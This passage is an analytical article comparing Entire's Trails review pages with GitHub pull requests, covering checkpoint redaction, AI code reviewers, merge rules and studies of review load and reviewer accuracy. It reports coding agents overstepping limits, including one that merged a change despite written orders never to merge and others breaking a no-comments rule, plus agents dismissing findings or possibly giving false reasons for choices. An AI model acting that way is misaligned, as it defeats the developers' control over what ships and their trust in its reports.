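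Many reviewers will read a summary instead of the full log. Entire can have an AI model summarize each checkpoint, covering the intent, the outcome, any friction and what remains to be done. The summary is much quicker to read, but writing it can introduce further mistakes. If the agent gave a false reason for choosing fastcount, the summary will probably repeat it and leave out the parts of the log that might have made a reader suspicious.

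### Who can read the prompts

Checkpoints are stored in the repository, so anyone who can read the repository can read them, which means everyone if the repository is public. Entire's *Security & Privacy* states this and recommends a private repository for customer data, internal credentials and regulated material.

The problem is milder in private repositories, but Danjou pointed out that it matters in organizations where people have different levels of access. A contractor who needs the code for one service would also get every recorded conversation about it, including any in which a developer pasted a customer's complaint or speculated about a security hole. Developers may also write prompts more freely than pull request comments, and not expect their colleagues to read them a year later.

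Before writing a checkpoint, Entire replaces anything in the transcript that it recognizes as a secret with the word `REDACTED`. It looks for several hundred known password and access key formats, web and database addresses that contain a password, and values assigned to names such as `DB_PASSWORD`. Teams can add their own patterns, for example to redact project codenames.

Another rule looks for strings that seem random, as many keys do. It applies to runs of at least ten letters and digits and measures their Shannon entropy, which is higher the more varied the characters are:

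H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the string made up of the character c. Entire redacts the string if H is above 4.5. Assuming Entire applies this standard formula to each string separately, a string needs at least 23 different characters to trigger the rule, because even when no character repeats, H reaches only 4.46 for 22 characters. A random 16-character password can't trigger it, and neither can a hexadecimal key of any length, since hexadecimal uses only 16 different characters. Entire's other rules catch many of these by their format or the name next to them, but a short password in the middle of an ordinary sentence could well get through. Entire lists short passwords and predictable tokens among the things it may miss.

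The table shows what a team should expect if it enabled Entire with version 0.10.0 or later and kept the default settings.

| In the session | In the pushed checkpoint |
|---|---|
| An access key in a known format | Redacted |
| A database address that includes a real password | Redacted |
| A customer's email address or phone number | Readable, unless the team turns on detection of personal data |
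| A customer's name | Readable, unless the team writes a pattern for it |
| A screenshot of a dashboard | Unchanged, because Entire doesn't scan images |
| A secret in a field named `path` | Readable, because Entire skips such fields to avoid false alarms |
| The names and locations of touched files | Readable |

Entire can run an optional model from OpenAI, the Privacy Filter, to find names and other personal details that fixed patterns miss. The filter works only with the old shared branch, so repositories that use the newer default storage push their checkpoints without it, even if a team has switched it on. Entire warns about this in its documentation, but someone who reads only the settings file could easily believe the filter is working.

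Redaction applies only to the session record. If an agent writes a password into a source file, the password still reaches the forge in the developer's own commit. Shadow branches also contain unredacted copies of source files. Entire doesn't push these branches and warns developers not to push them by hand.

Entire calls redaction "a safety net rather than a guarantee" and advises people to read their checkpoints before the first push. That's good advice for one session, but hardly anyone will keep doing it with a dozen agents running. It is more dependable to turn off checkpoint pushing, though reviewers elsewhere then can't read the sessions, or to send checkpoints to a separate repository with its own list of readers. The separate repository suits open-source developers who want to keep their prompts private.

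When an outside contributor copies such a public project, the copy includes the project's setting for the separate repository. Entire ignores that setting when it appears to belong to someone else, and sends the checkpoints to the contributor's copy instead. This keeps outsiders' sessions out of the project's private store, but if the contributor's copy is public, their prompts are public too.

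## How reviewing a trail differs from reviewing a GitHub pull request

GitHub's developer conference, Universe, ran on 28 and 29 October, starting two days after Entire's launch. *GitHub Universe 2026* (Parikh, 2026) presents GitHub as covering the whole path from an idea to delivered software, which is also roughly Entire's pitch for Trails. According to *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026), agents now start 40% of pull requests, and developers have pushed code 17.9 billion times this year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. GitHub has kept the pull request but rebuilt much of the reviewing that happens there, and several features that would have set Trails apart two years ago now have a GitHub counterpart.

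### Copilot as a reviewer

Copilot code review, part of GitHub's Copilot line of AI coding tools, reads a pull request, comments on particular lines and suggests fixes that a developer can commit directly. Developers can request a review with one click, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents*. A team can also have GitHub request one automatically when a pull request opens and again after each push.

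GitHub announced changes to Copilot code review at least seven times between late August and the end of November 2026. Before then, the tool couldn't automatically review pull requests opened by bots, including GitHub's own coding agent, because there was no licensed user to charge. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), the first of several posts with that title, announced that organizations could pay for these reviews directly. The same update added support for very large pull requests.

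Teams can choose how much effort Copilot puts into a review. GitHub has used the Balanced level by default since 2 October, and on 17 November it added an Adaptive level, which reviews routine changes quickly. A deeper level called Max, for high-stakes changes, followed on 30 November, according to Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026). Copilot now combines several independent AI reviewers, so that idea is no longer unique to Entire. Teams can also extend Copilot's reviews with agent skills, which are written instructions for particular tasks, and with connections to outside tools. Both are generally available.

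Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that this assessment doesn't count toward merge requirements. The assessment is the closest thing GitHub has to Entire's Human Review Required score. A team can also turn on formal approvals by Copilot, a preview feature that is off by default. These approvals presumably do count toward merge requirements, since they would otherwise add little to the assessment. If so, one agent could approve a change on GitHub that another agent wrote.

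GitHub Code Quality, a separate product, rates a repository's reliability and maintainability by a simple rule. In GitHub's example, a repository's reliability is "Poor" because it still has Error-level findings, and the score can't improve until someone clears all of them, no matter how many lesser warnings the team fixes. Readers can work out why that score is low, but to understand Entire's scores they have to rely on the reasons the review agent gives.

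### Merge rules, session logs and limits

GitHub's equivalent of gates is a ruleset, a list of conditions that an administrator sets for a repository's important branches. The administrator can require a certain number of people to approve, require named checks (usually CI results) to pass, and block the merge until someone resolves every comment thread. Futurum Group's *GitHub Boldly Maps Out The Agentic Development Universe* adds that organizations can enforce their Code Quality standards through rulesets.

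Until recently, anyone with write access to a GitHub repository could dismiss a review that was blocking a merge, according to the newsletter Main Branch. Required reviews therefore offered limited protection. Administrators can now choose which people, teams or apps can dismiss reviews. Entire may need a similar control for dismissing findings.

GitHub also records what its own coding agent, Copilot, does. A developer can assign Copilot an issue, which is GitHub's page for a task or bug report. GitHub says Copilot then works in the background, opens a pull request and tags the developer for review. The reviewer can open the session's log from the pull request. Since GitHub's Universe conference, developers have been able to move these cloud sessions between GitHub's desktop app, the code editor VS Code, the command line and the web.

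These logs don't cover sessions that developers run on their laptops with another company's agent. GitHub (2026) acknowledged a wider problem in June, writing that code was arriving in pull requests without a clear record of what the agent had tried or checked. GitHub was promoting its new desktop app at the time, but it had little reason to invent a complaint about its own product.

GitHub lets maintainers set pull request limits, which it recommends for managing the number of contributions to a repository. These limits matter most to public projects, where strangers using coding agents can submit more proposals than the maintainers can read. Entire doesn't list an equivalent limit among the features on its home page.

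The other is the stacked pull request, which is in public preview and splits a large change into an ordered series of small ones. A developer could divide the 1,230 new lines of the rate-limiting change into a counter, the rules for who is exempt, and the error message for blocked customers, so that her colleague would review three short diffs in order. Stacking makes the code easier to read, while a trail's scores are meant to reduce how much of it anyone has to read.

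### The two side by side

The table compares the two products as of early December 2026. Its last column shows whether each difference is a new capability, a changed default, or a new arrangement of information that GitHub users already have.

| | GitHub pull request | Trail | What Trails changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the work starts | An issue, a task for an agent or a branch. The pull request needs code before it can open. | A written goal or a first push. The trail can exist before any code. | Arrangement: the goal and the review share one page |
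| What the page shows first | The description, then a timeline of commits and comments | Scores, with the state of the gates | Mostly arrangement, though separate scores for each change are new |
| Who reviews, and when | People, and Copilot on request or automatically | Several review agents after every push, and people if the team requires them | Default |
| What remains of the agent's session | Logs from agents that GitHub runs in its cloud | Prompts, replies and tool calls from any supported agent, including one on a laptop | New capability, though it comes from Checkpoints |
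| How problems are tracked | Comment threads that people or Copilot resolve | Findings with a severity, which people or agents resolve or dismiss | Mostly arrangement |
| What can block a merge | Missing approvals, failed checks, open threads or poor code quality, if the team's rules say so | Open findings, failed CI or missing approvals | Default: findings block from the start |
| Can one item span repositories? | No, but Copilot can use context from other repositories | Yes, according to the home page | New capability |
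| Who pays for AI review | The holder of a Copilot plan, or the organization | The user, who buys model tokens in advance after a $100 credit | Default: no subscription |

A team doesn't need Trails to get the capability in the session row. Entire's command-line tool also works with repositories on GitHub, and several commits in dipree's pull request there have a checkpoint ID. Trails lists the sessions beside the change, so the reviewer doesn't have to look them up. A team that only uses GitHub's cloud agent already has logs to read.

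Entire's own descriptions conflict on whether a trail can cover several repositories. The home page advertises a view across repositories, but the glossary defines a trail as "covering one branch and one pull request". The glossary may be older than the feature, or it may describe only trails that sit on top of a GitHub pull request. If the home page is right, the view across repositories is probably the clearest example of something Trails can do that GitHub can't. GitHub's new Copilot projects come close because they run agents in several repositories at once, but each repository's changes still need their own pull request.

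Trails and GitHub pull requests used to differ more in how they track problems. A developer can now give a reason when she resolves a Copilot comment, much as Entire expects a reason for dismissing a finding. Copilot also rechecks the code after a push and resolves any of its own comments that the new commit has addressed, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). This is a sensible default because the reviewer, not the author, confirms the fix. But it isn't a strict safeguard, because a pull request's author can also resolve threads, and so could a coding agent using her account.

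On Entire, open findings block a trail by default, according to the glossary. On GitHub, a Copilot comment about a security hole doesn't block a merge unless an administrator has turned on the rule that requires open threads to be resolved. A GitHub administrator could get nearly the same result as Entire in a few minutes, but the difference matters because many teams never change the defaults.

Pricing also differs less than it appears to in the table. Since GitHub Universe, Enterprise customers have been able to use every Copilot feature without a separate subscription and pay for the AI credits they use, so both companies now offer some form of metered pricing.

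### One change on both platforms

Suppose a developer makes the rate-limiting change with Claude Code on her laptop. As before, the agent counts requests by an address that customers can fake. Halfway through, she tells it to exempt one large customer, but she forgets to mention the exemption to anyone. The matching change to the client library is in a second repository.

On GitHub, a product manager has described the goal in an issue. The developer pushes her branch, opens a pull request and links it to the issue. CI runs, and Copilot comments that customers can get around the limit by faking the address. She has Claude Code fix this and push again. Copilot then resolves its comment and judges the pull request ready to approve.

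Her colleague then opens the page and sees her description, the commits, the resolved comment, the passing checks and Copilot's overview comment, which GitHub made more compact in November. Since a change GitHub (2026) made in March, he can keep most of this open beside the diff. He has to decide how many of the 1,230 lines to read himself. If he reads the right file, he finds the exemption for the large customer, but nothing on the page explains it, so he has to ask. He also has to find the client library's pull request and make sure the two merge in a safe order.

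On Entire, the product manager writes the same goal in a trail, and the developer links her branch and pushes. The review agents report the same weakness as a high-severity finding. Claude Code fixes it and pushes again, and a person or an agent marks the finding as resolved.

The colleague first sees the current scores beside those from earlier pushes. The page also shows that CI has passed and no findings block the merge, and it links to the Claude Code session. If the Intent drift score has risen because of the exemption, he can open the session and find the developer's instruction to add it, without interrupting her. If the review agents missed the exemption, he is worse off than a GitHub reviewer who read the diff, since he may have no reason to open the right file. The same trail can include the client library's change, though he may still have to work out the merge order himself.

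The reviewer faces much the same decision in both systems. He has to judge whether the code does what the company wants, whether he has seen enough of it, and whether one customer should be exempt at all. The last question is for the product manager, and no score or passing test can settle it.

### What stays the same, and what "replace" means

Trails and GitHub pull requests both rely on Git branches, CI and human approvals, and Git can produce the same diff on either platform. In Trails, the findings from checks and evaluations refer to lines in that diff. Nesbitt writes that Trails runs these checks and evaluations on every push "instead of a pull request diff", which describes what the reviewer starts with.

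A team can also use both at once by mirroring a GitHub repository on Entire and opening a trail over an ordinary GitHub pull request. An administrator of the GitHub organization has to install Entire's app first. According to Entire's documentation, GitHub stays the source of truth and Entire sends every push on a mirrored branch back to it. Access to the mirror follows GitHub's permissions, but Entire updates it only once an hour, so a contractor who loses access on GitHub might still be able to read the mirror until the next update.

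Agents can also push to branches whose names begin with `entire/unmirrored/`, which stay on Entire. Entire offers these for when GitHub is down or many agents are pushing at once. GitHub never receives these branches, so nobody can open a pull request for them there, and Copilot can't review them until someone pushes the work to an ordinary branch.

When a team uses a trail on top of a pull request, an open finding in the trail may not prevent a merge on GitHub. If the pull request has all the approvals and checks that GitHub's ruleset requires, someone could merge it there unless Entire reports the trail's state to GitHub as a required check. Entire's documentation on mirrors doesn't describe such a check. A team can find out whether an open finding blocks the merge by leaving a harmless one open on a test branch and trying to merge the branch from GitHub.

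Conversely, a trail might be ready while GitHub still lacks an approval. GitHub's rules should prevail because the main version is there, and the team would then have to keep two sets of conditions consistent. The team may also pay for two sets of AI reviews, one from Copilot and one from Entire's agents, that look for some of the same mistakes.

A trail replaces the pull request for a repository that Entire hosts itself. The team proposes, reviews and approves changes in the trail and has no GitHub page to go back to. For a mirrored repository, a trail adds a second review page, so calling it a replacement is misleading.

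In May, Entire's own developers worked with both a trail and a GitHub pull request. A pull request by dipree for a new Trails command had a trail, but Copilot and Bugbot, a review agent from the code editor company Cursor, both commented on GitHub. Copilot left three comments and Bugbot reported two potential problems, so anyone who wanted to see all the feedback still had to read the pull request.

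## The argument for replacing the pull request

Entire's developers still had to read two pages in May, but Dohmke wants teams to drop the pull request. His posts and Entire's home page together amount to an argument with four steps:

1. Agents produce more code than people can read.
2. When coding agents and review agents answer each other, the timeline of a pull request turns into a log that no longer helps the person who decides on the merge.
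3. Scores and findings give that person what the decision requires.
4. Teams should therefore build review around scores and findings, and not around a conversation.

Dohmke made the first claim in February, when he wrote that agents generate code faster than any human could reasonably understand. The second comes from his launch post in October. The third comes from Entire's home page, which promises that evals will flag errors "so reviewers focus where it matters" but doesn't specify how much a reviewer should still read. Cherry Ventures, which has invested in Entire, similarly argues in *The Fourth Generation of Version Control* that the pull request wasn't designed for agents and that code review is becoming "intent review". Cursor has also built a forge for agents, Origin, and Entire claims to handle pushes six times faster, according to Kelly.

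### How much more there is to read

GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*). Monthly pushes rose from 0.69 billion to 3.35 billion, and pull request merges nearly quadrupled.

Commit counts are the least useful of these figures for judging how much people have to review. In *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development*, the GitHub engineer Celenza (2026) explains that an agent working in a tight loop commits after nearly every action. A developer who fixes the retry rule by hand might make two commits and an agent might make 15, but the reviewer reads the same few changed lines either way. Dolezal adds that totals for the whole platform don't show how much useful work any one team completes. Many of the commits presumably come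 from experiments that nobody planned to review.

The totals are also hard to reconcile. Dolezal cites an August update from GitHub that put monthly commits at 2.9 billion, up from 1.4 billion in April. *The pull request outlived its obituaries and got a bigger job* (Kravets, 2026) gives GitHub's total for all of 2025 as 1 billion. But if the September 2026 figure is a little over five times the one from a year before, September 2025 alone had about 1.4 billion. The growth is surely real, but GitHub is probably counting different things in different posts, so the size of the growth depends on the post.

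Merged pull requests are a better measure, because pull requests are what reviewers have in their queues. GitHub had about 25 million a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million by June 2026. Some of that growth may come from new developers and new projects, which bring their own reviewers. Kravets also reports pull requests per person, which allows for this. At CodeRabbit, the AI review company that published his article, that figure rose by an average of 59% between November 2025 and July 2026.

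*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people about pull requests written by AI. 77.8% said they had seen more pull requests that needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

But human review has not collapsed everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 open-source repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. About 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use got a formal review from someone other than the author, and this share held steady from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor eliminated that gap, so a small number of very prolific people probably caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run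 many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on review load comes from one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It estimated the effect of AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, and accounted for other trends using colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

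The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't just cutting the same work into smaller pieces. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer.

Review bots made up much of the difference. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. These percentages don't show how much the totals changed, so the table applies them to a team that went from 100 pull requests to 310 in the same length of time. The figures are approximate and depend on the researchers having measured the shares and the growth from roughly the same starting point.

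| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 155 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People at this company were commenting on more pull requests than before, so they hadn't stopped reviewing. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed had grown ninefold. This supports Dohmke's first premise about as well as data from one company can.

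The extra unread code did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because teams revert a change when it fails visibly and soon. A missing permission check can go unnoticed for a year, and code that is hard to maintain rarely gets reverted at all. The company was also an unusually favorable case, with no limits on AI spending and many new repositories.

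Whether there is more code than people can read depends partly on how much code an organization chooses to produce. The company's reviewers fell behind partly because management had set a target for output but none for review. He and colleagues recommend setting both targets and deciding in advance which changes may merge without a human reader.

### When agents fill the timeline

A long repair loop illustrates Dohmke's second premise. Suppose that four review agents each comment on the rate-limiting branch, and the coding agent answers each comment and pushes a fix. After six such rounds, the page has 48 messages. The colleague who has to approve the change only wants to know which problems are still open and whether anyone intended the exemption for the large customer. Both answers are in the messages, but he would have to search for them. Two days after Trails launched, Cornelißen called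 the idea worth a look for this reason, writing that anyone who stacks agent reviews in pull requests already knows the problem.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments on pull requests over the 28 months. Their share was presumably higher by the end, because automated review spread quickly there. This fits Dohmke's description, but a count of comments doesn't show whether they got in anyone's way. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) is based on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code. The developers described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, but they also said AI review improved quality and speed. They used it to understand pull requests and decide where to look first. This suggests that agents' comments can help the person deciding, at least until there are too many.

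A team can reduce clutter in the timeline without giving up the pull request. GitHub already resolves some of Copilot's comments automatically and puts an overview in one place. The developer could also run the review agents on her laptop and open the pull request only when they have nothing left to report. Her colleague would then see an uncluttered timeline, but he might want to know what the agents had found and how she dealt with it.

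### Keeping the pull request and improving it

The best reply to Dohmke comes from the developer Richard (2026), in *What My Pull Requests Look Like Now*. He accepts Dohmke's first premise and expects people to read less and less of the code that agents write, and maybe one day almost none. But he concludes that this makes the pull request matter more, because a reviewer who doesn't read the code has to judge a change by its goal, the decisions behind it and the proof that it works.

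Richard has his agents start every pull request with a line on whether he only set the task, wrote a specification first, or worked out the design with the agent, and whether he has read the result. The agent then adds evidence suited to the change, such as same-size screenshots for a page, the output before and after a bug fix, or repeated measurements for a speed improvement. Developers used to skip this step because it took too long, but an agent can do it in a few minutes.

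One of Richard's examples fixes an assistant on the website of Nuxt, a web framework. The assistant couldn't read long texts that users pasted in. The pull request shows the old and new versions answering the same question about the same pasted text. The comparison also exposed a second bug, in which the old version labeled an error report as a settings file. Another example switches the assistant to a different AI model. His agent graded answers to six typical questions and found the new model 2.6 times faster and 12 times cheaper at the same quality. The pull request's description includes the limits of the test.

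For the retry change, such a pull request could show that the old code sends ten requests to a dead server in quick succession, while the new code sends three with pauses between them. A reviewer would learn more from that than from a retry score of 92%.

This method is weak because the agent that wrote the code also picks the evidence. A pull request for the rate limiter could show that the 101st request in a minute fails without showing that a made-up address resets the count. A separate review agent might try the made-up address. The author's evidence and a separate reviewer's findings therefore work well together, and a team could put Richard's kind of evidence in a trail's description.

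Kravets defends the pull request on different grounds. He wants it to hold the whole story of a change: the issue, the agent's activity, the test results, the security findings, the discussion and the approval. He also describes two CodeRabbit products, one that sorts waiting pull requests by how much damage a mistake could do and another that groups a large diff into layers and puts them in a sensible reading order. CodeRabbit sells these tools to people who review pull requests, so it would lose business if pull requests disappeared. Kravets also quotes Ashley Wolf, GitHub's director of open source, who says pull requests are "far from dead". GitHub also benefits if pull requests survive, while Entire and Cherry Ventures benefit if they are replaced.

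Kravets's list nearly describes a trail. Kravets and Dohmke largely agree on what the person deciding should see, but disagree about whether teams need a new product to show it. The company in the study by He and colleagues complicates Dohmke's case for one. Late in the study, it began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, all in ordinary GitHub repositories. It was still using pull requests even though it was merging code that no person had read.

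These premises don't establish that teams should replace the pull request. If agents write too much to read, their comments clutter the timeline, and scores are reliable enough to decide by, then a team should put the scores at the top of the page and move the agents' exchanges out of the way. It could do that on a pull request. A trail can also begin before any code exists and may cover several repositories. Those are better reasons to prefer it, but the argument doesn't include them.

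### What a team loses with less discussion

Finding mistakes is only one purpose of code review. He and his colleagues cite two studies, by Bacchelli and Bird (2013) and by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), for the view that it also passes on knowledge. If the title of the second, *Code reviews do not find bugs*, is even partly true, the other purposes matter more than most teams assume.

Scores and findings mostly help find mistakes. If a review agent had suggested the random pause in the retry example, the fix would have been the same, but the colleague would have learned nothing about the code. He and colleagues warn that a team's understanding of its own software can decline in this way without affecting the numbers that managers watch.

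Replacing pull requests would lose less discussion than one might think. Even before the mandate, people at that company commented on only 39% of pull requests and approved about half without commenting. By April 2026, the share with a human comment had fallen to 21%. Trails didn't cause that decline, since the company was using pull requests, but a page that leads with scores probably won't reverse it.

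Trails probably still have discussions, since the April version of the record had room for one and an example finding on Entire's home page mentions them. A new colleague can also read the goal and the agent sessions, which explain more than many pull request threads do. But he has to choose to look at them, whereas a review request arrives in his queue without his seeking it out.

Accountability is a separate problem. Kravets argues that a quick approval was tolerable when the author could answer for the code. An agent can't, so he thinks an approval now has to mean that a person understood the change and accepts responsibility for it. The Kubernetes project similarly lets contributors use AI to write a change, but requires a human contributor to understand it and be able to defend it in review.

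Trails and pull requests encourage different review habits, though neither can prove that a reviewer understood the code. A reviewer who approves a change after looking at four good scores can sincerely say he followed the process, but if the code then leaks customer data, he will have trouble explaining what he was responsible for.

### Who gets to merge

Some companies no longer have humans review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* quotes StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid humans to review code. Other developers let agents do nearly everything except merge. In *The Agent That Never Merges*, Hutchison (2026) describes a system at his company, Vycari, that sorts issues, plans the work and writes the code overnight, then leaves the pull requests for a person.

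Grazier (2026) found in *Only the Human Merges* that telling agents not to merge wasn't enough to stop them. He is the only person working on Whelk, a software project with 2,364 commits in its first 108 days, of which 1,551 list an AI model as co-author. He instructed his agents in writing never to merge, but one merged a change on 24 September. Four days later he took away the agents' permission to merge on the server, and none has merged since. Agents had also added about 1,200 code comments in seven weeks despite a written rule against them. He writes that agents usually found a good local reason for an exception, so he now enforces any rule he cares about with a check or a permission.

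Grazier's agents also can't close a task, choose the next one, answer their own questions or start a release. A panel of review agents reads every change, but its verdict is only advice. When an agent reports a problem, only Grazier may decide that it is acceptable.

A team could follow most of these rules on Trails by turning on the gate for human approval and giving its agents accounts that can push but can't approve or merge. The separate accounts matter because a coding agent often works under its developer's login. When it does, the server can't distinguish the developer's approval from the agent's.

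Findings don't fit as well into Grazier's scheme if agents can still dismiss them, as they apparently could in May. An agent that dismisses a finding decides that a problem is acceptable, and may also remove the last obstacle to a merge. A team that shares Grazier's view would want only people to dismiss findings.

Trails conflicts most with another of Grazier's rules, that agents may not suggest ways for him to check less, such as sampling or letting some kinds of work ship on tests alone. Entire designed its Human Review Required score to make such suggestions. Grazier thinks a long queue means the pieces of work are too large, so he works on one branch at a time and keeps each under 1,500 hand-written lines. The rate-limiting branch, with 1,230 lines added and 228 removed, would just fit within that limit.

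This also answers Dohmke's first premise, because Grazier doesn't let agents produce more than he can read. The project therefore moves only as fast as one person can read carefully, which he considers the right limit for software that holds people's private data. He sells advice on managing agents, and he has no colleagues waiting for him to finish reading. A company that has promised to double its output would find his limit much harder to accept, and it might not need one for an internal dashboard. Trails has separate gates for each repository, so the company could require human approval for changes to its payment code and let dashboard changes merge without it.

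## Whether scores from AI reviewers can replace reading the code

A company that lets dashboard changes merge without human approval relies on the review agents to notice what a human reader would have noticed. According to Bishop, Entire claimed at the launch that developers can merge without reading every line. Developers already do this, since hardly anyone reads every line of a 1,230-line branch. The claim is only interesting if developers can use good scores to tell which changes are safe to leave unread.

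To judge whether scores can replace reading the code, a team would need to know how often defective changes get good scores and sound ones get bad scores. No such figures for Trails, from Entire or anyone else, had turned up by early December 2026. Entire publishes a speed comparison in which its servers handle 418 pushes a second and GitHub's handle 4.7, but its home page has nothing similar for review quality.

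The best available evidence comes from tests of similar agents. Cornelißen says that Claude Code and Codex produce Trails' reviews. Researchers have tested both as reviewers, along with many of the models that such products run on.

### How many bugs the agents find

The largest recent test is in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). They collected 1,800 past changes that each introduced a bug people later confirmed and fixed, 1,000 from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two huge private repositories at one company. In about half of the open-source cases, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge. In the rest, someone reported it after the merge.

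Each review agent received the repository, the diff and the author's description, with no hint that there was a bug. It wrote a list of findings, most severe first, and three AI models judged whether any of the first five described the known bug. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in the open-source changes. It found 79.6% of those that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

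That last figure is the best evidence in Entire's favor. All of those bugs had got past whatever review the project did, and the agent would have caught nearly two thirds of them. The models are also improving fast. Claude Opus 4.6, only five months older than Opus 5, found 47.7% in the same test. Newer models have come out since, so today's agents probably find more.

The results were up to 25.5% worse on the company's private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, so the agents more often needed to know something about the rest of the system. This difference accounted for about a fifth of the gap in results. Another possible reason is that the models saw the open-source projects, including the later bug fixes, during training, whereas they can't have seen the private code. Most companies that might pay for Trails also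 have private code, though usually much less of it.

The odds of finding the bug also fell as changes got larger, by about 40% for each standard deviation of size on a logarithmic scale. The typical open-source change in the test had 189 changed lines, while the rate-limiting branch on Entire's home page has 1,458.

Other tests have produced much lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 174 changes from open-source Python projects, each with one known defect. The best agents found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1%. The paper concludes that review agents should assist people and should not decide what merges. However, the strongest model it used as a reviewer was GPT-5.2, so an agent running on a current model would probably find more.

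*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) covers products closer to Trails. It tested Claude Code, Codex and two other tools on issues that human reviewers had raised in real pull requests, and found that current tools identify about 40% of them. FeatBit's *Are AI code review tools better than human reviewers* gives scores of 32.1% for Claude Code, 20.1% for Codex, and 41.5% for all four tools combined. The test can't show that people are better reviewers, because it only includes issues people raised, so they score 100% by definition. The benchmark also dates from March, before Opus 5.

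GitHub has its own benchmark, ReviewBench. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes, looked up the results on 11 October. The top entry of 28 was GitHub's Copilot code review, which found 26% of the confirmed issues.

| Test | Reviewer | What it had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, the best of ten models | Bugs that people later fixed | 71.9% |
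| Pereira and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the best of four models | One known defect per change | About 33% |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Claude Code, Codex and two others, combined | Issues that human reviewers raised | About 40% |
| ReviewBench, according to Foma | Copilot code review | Issues confirmed as real | 26% |

The figures are more consistent than they seem. An agent can find most serious bugs and still miss most of the issues a careful colleague would raise, because many of those concern naming, structure or the project's conventions. Yang and colleagues found that people were much better than agents at catching maintainability problems, while agents were better at catching severe bugs. A team that wants to stop reading code because its reviewers rarely find bugs might therefore do well with agents, but a team whose reviewers mostly keep the code tidy would lose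 more.

### False alarms

Yang and colleagues counted only the known bugs, so their test doesn't show whether the other findings were further bugs, trivia or mistakes. Opus 5 reported about six findings per change. On ReviewBench, 87.8% of Copilot's comments were correct.

A reviewer that raises few false alarms can still miss most defects. In the test by Pereira and colleagues, AI judges rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, but the tool found only one in twelve of the known defects. Developers who used it every day might reasonably have liked it. The delivery company DoorDash built its own test for AI reviewers for this reason, and warns that acceptance rates, thumbs-up ratings or a single overall score can make a reviewer look more useful than it is.

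Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study by Cihan and colleagues (2025) of 4,335 pull requests. Developers in the study acted on many AI comments but complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

On Trails, a coding agent often responds to the findings, which makes the share of findings that lead to an edit even less informative. A developer can ignore a comment they think is wrong, but an agent told to clear every finding may change correct code because of a mistaken one. The page would then show that finding as resolved.

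### Code that passes its tests

CI can catch some of what the review agents miss, but code that passes its tests may still not be good enough to merge. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to judge 296 AI-written changes. The changes were solutions to problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to check agents' fixes for real problems in open-source projects. The maintainers could reject a change because it didn't work, broke other code or was badly written. Their acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores.

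METR also showed the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR adjusted for this, so that a model with a 34% acceptance rate would count as 50%, and the 24-point gap remains after the adjustment. Still, these rejections make the maintainers' decisions an imperfect standard for judging AI reviewers.

The gap could be wider on a trail because a coding agent may write both the code and the tests in the same push, whereas the SWE-bench tests came with the benchmark. If the agent has misunderstood the rate limit, its tests will probably contain the same mistake. Newer models presumably write more acceptable code than the ones METR tested, which would narrow the gap.

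### When two reviewers miss the same bug

Trails runs several review agents on every push, so one agent may catch a problem that another misses. How much this helps depends on how often the agents miss the same problems.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of changes are defective, and that a review agent passes 30% of the defective changes and 90% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 changes, 500 are defective, and 150 of those pass. Of the 9,500 sound changes, 8,550 pass. So 150 of the 8,700 changes that pass, or about 1.7%, are defective.

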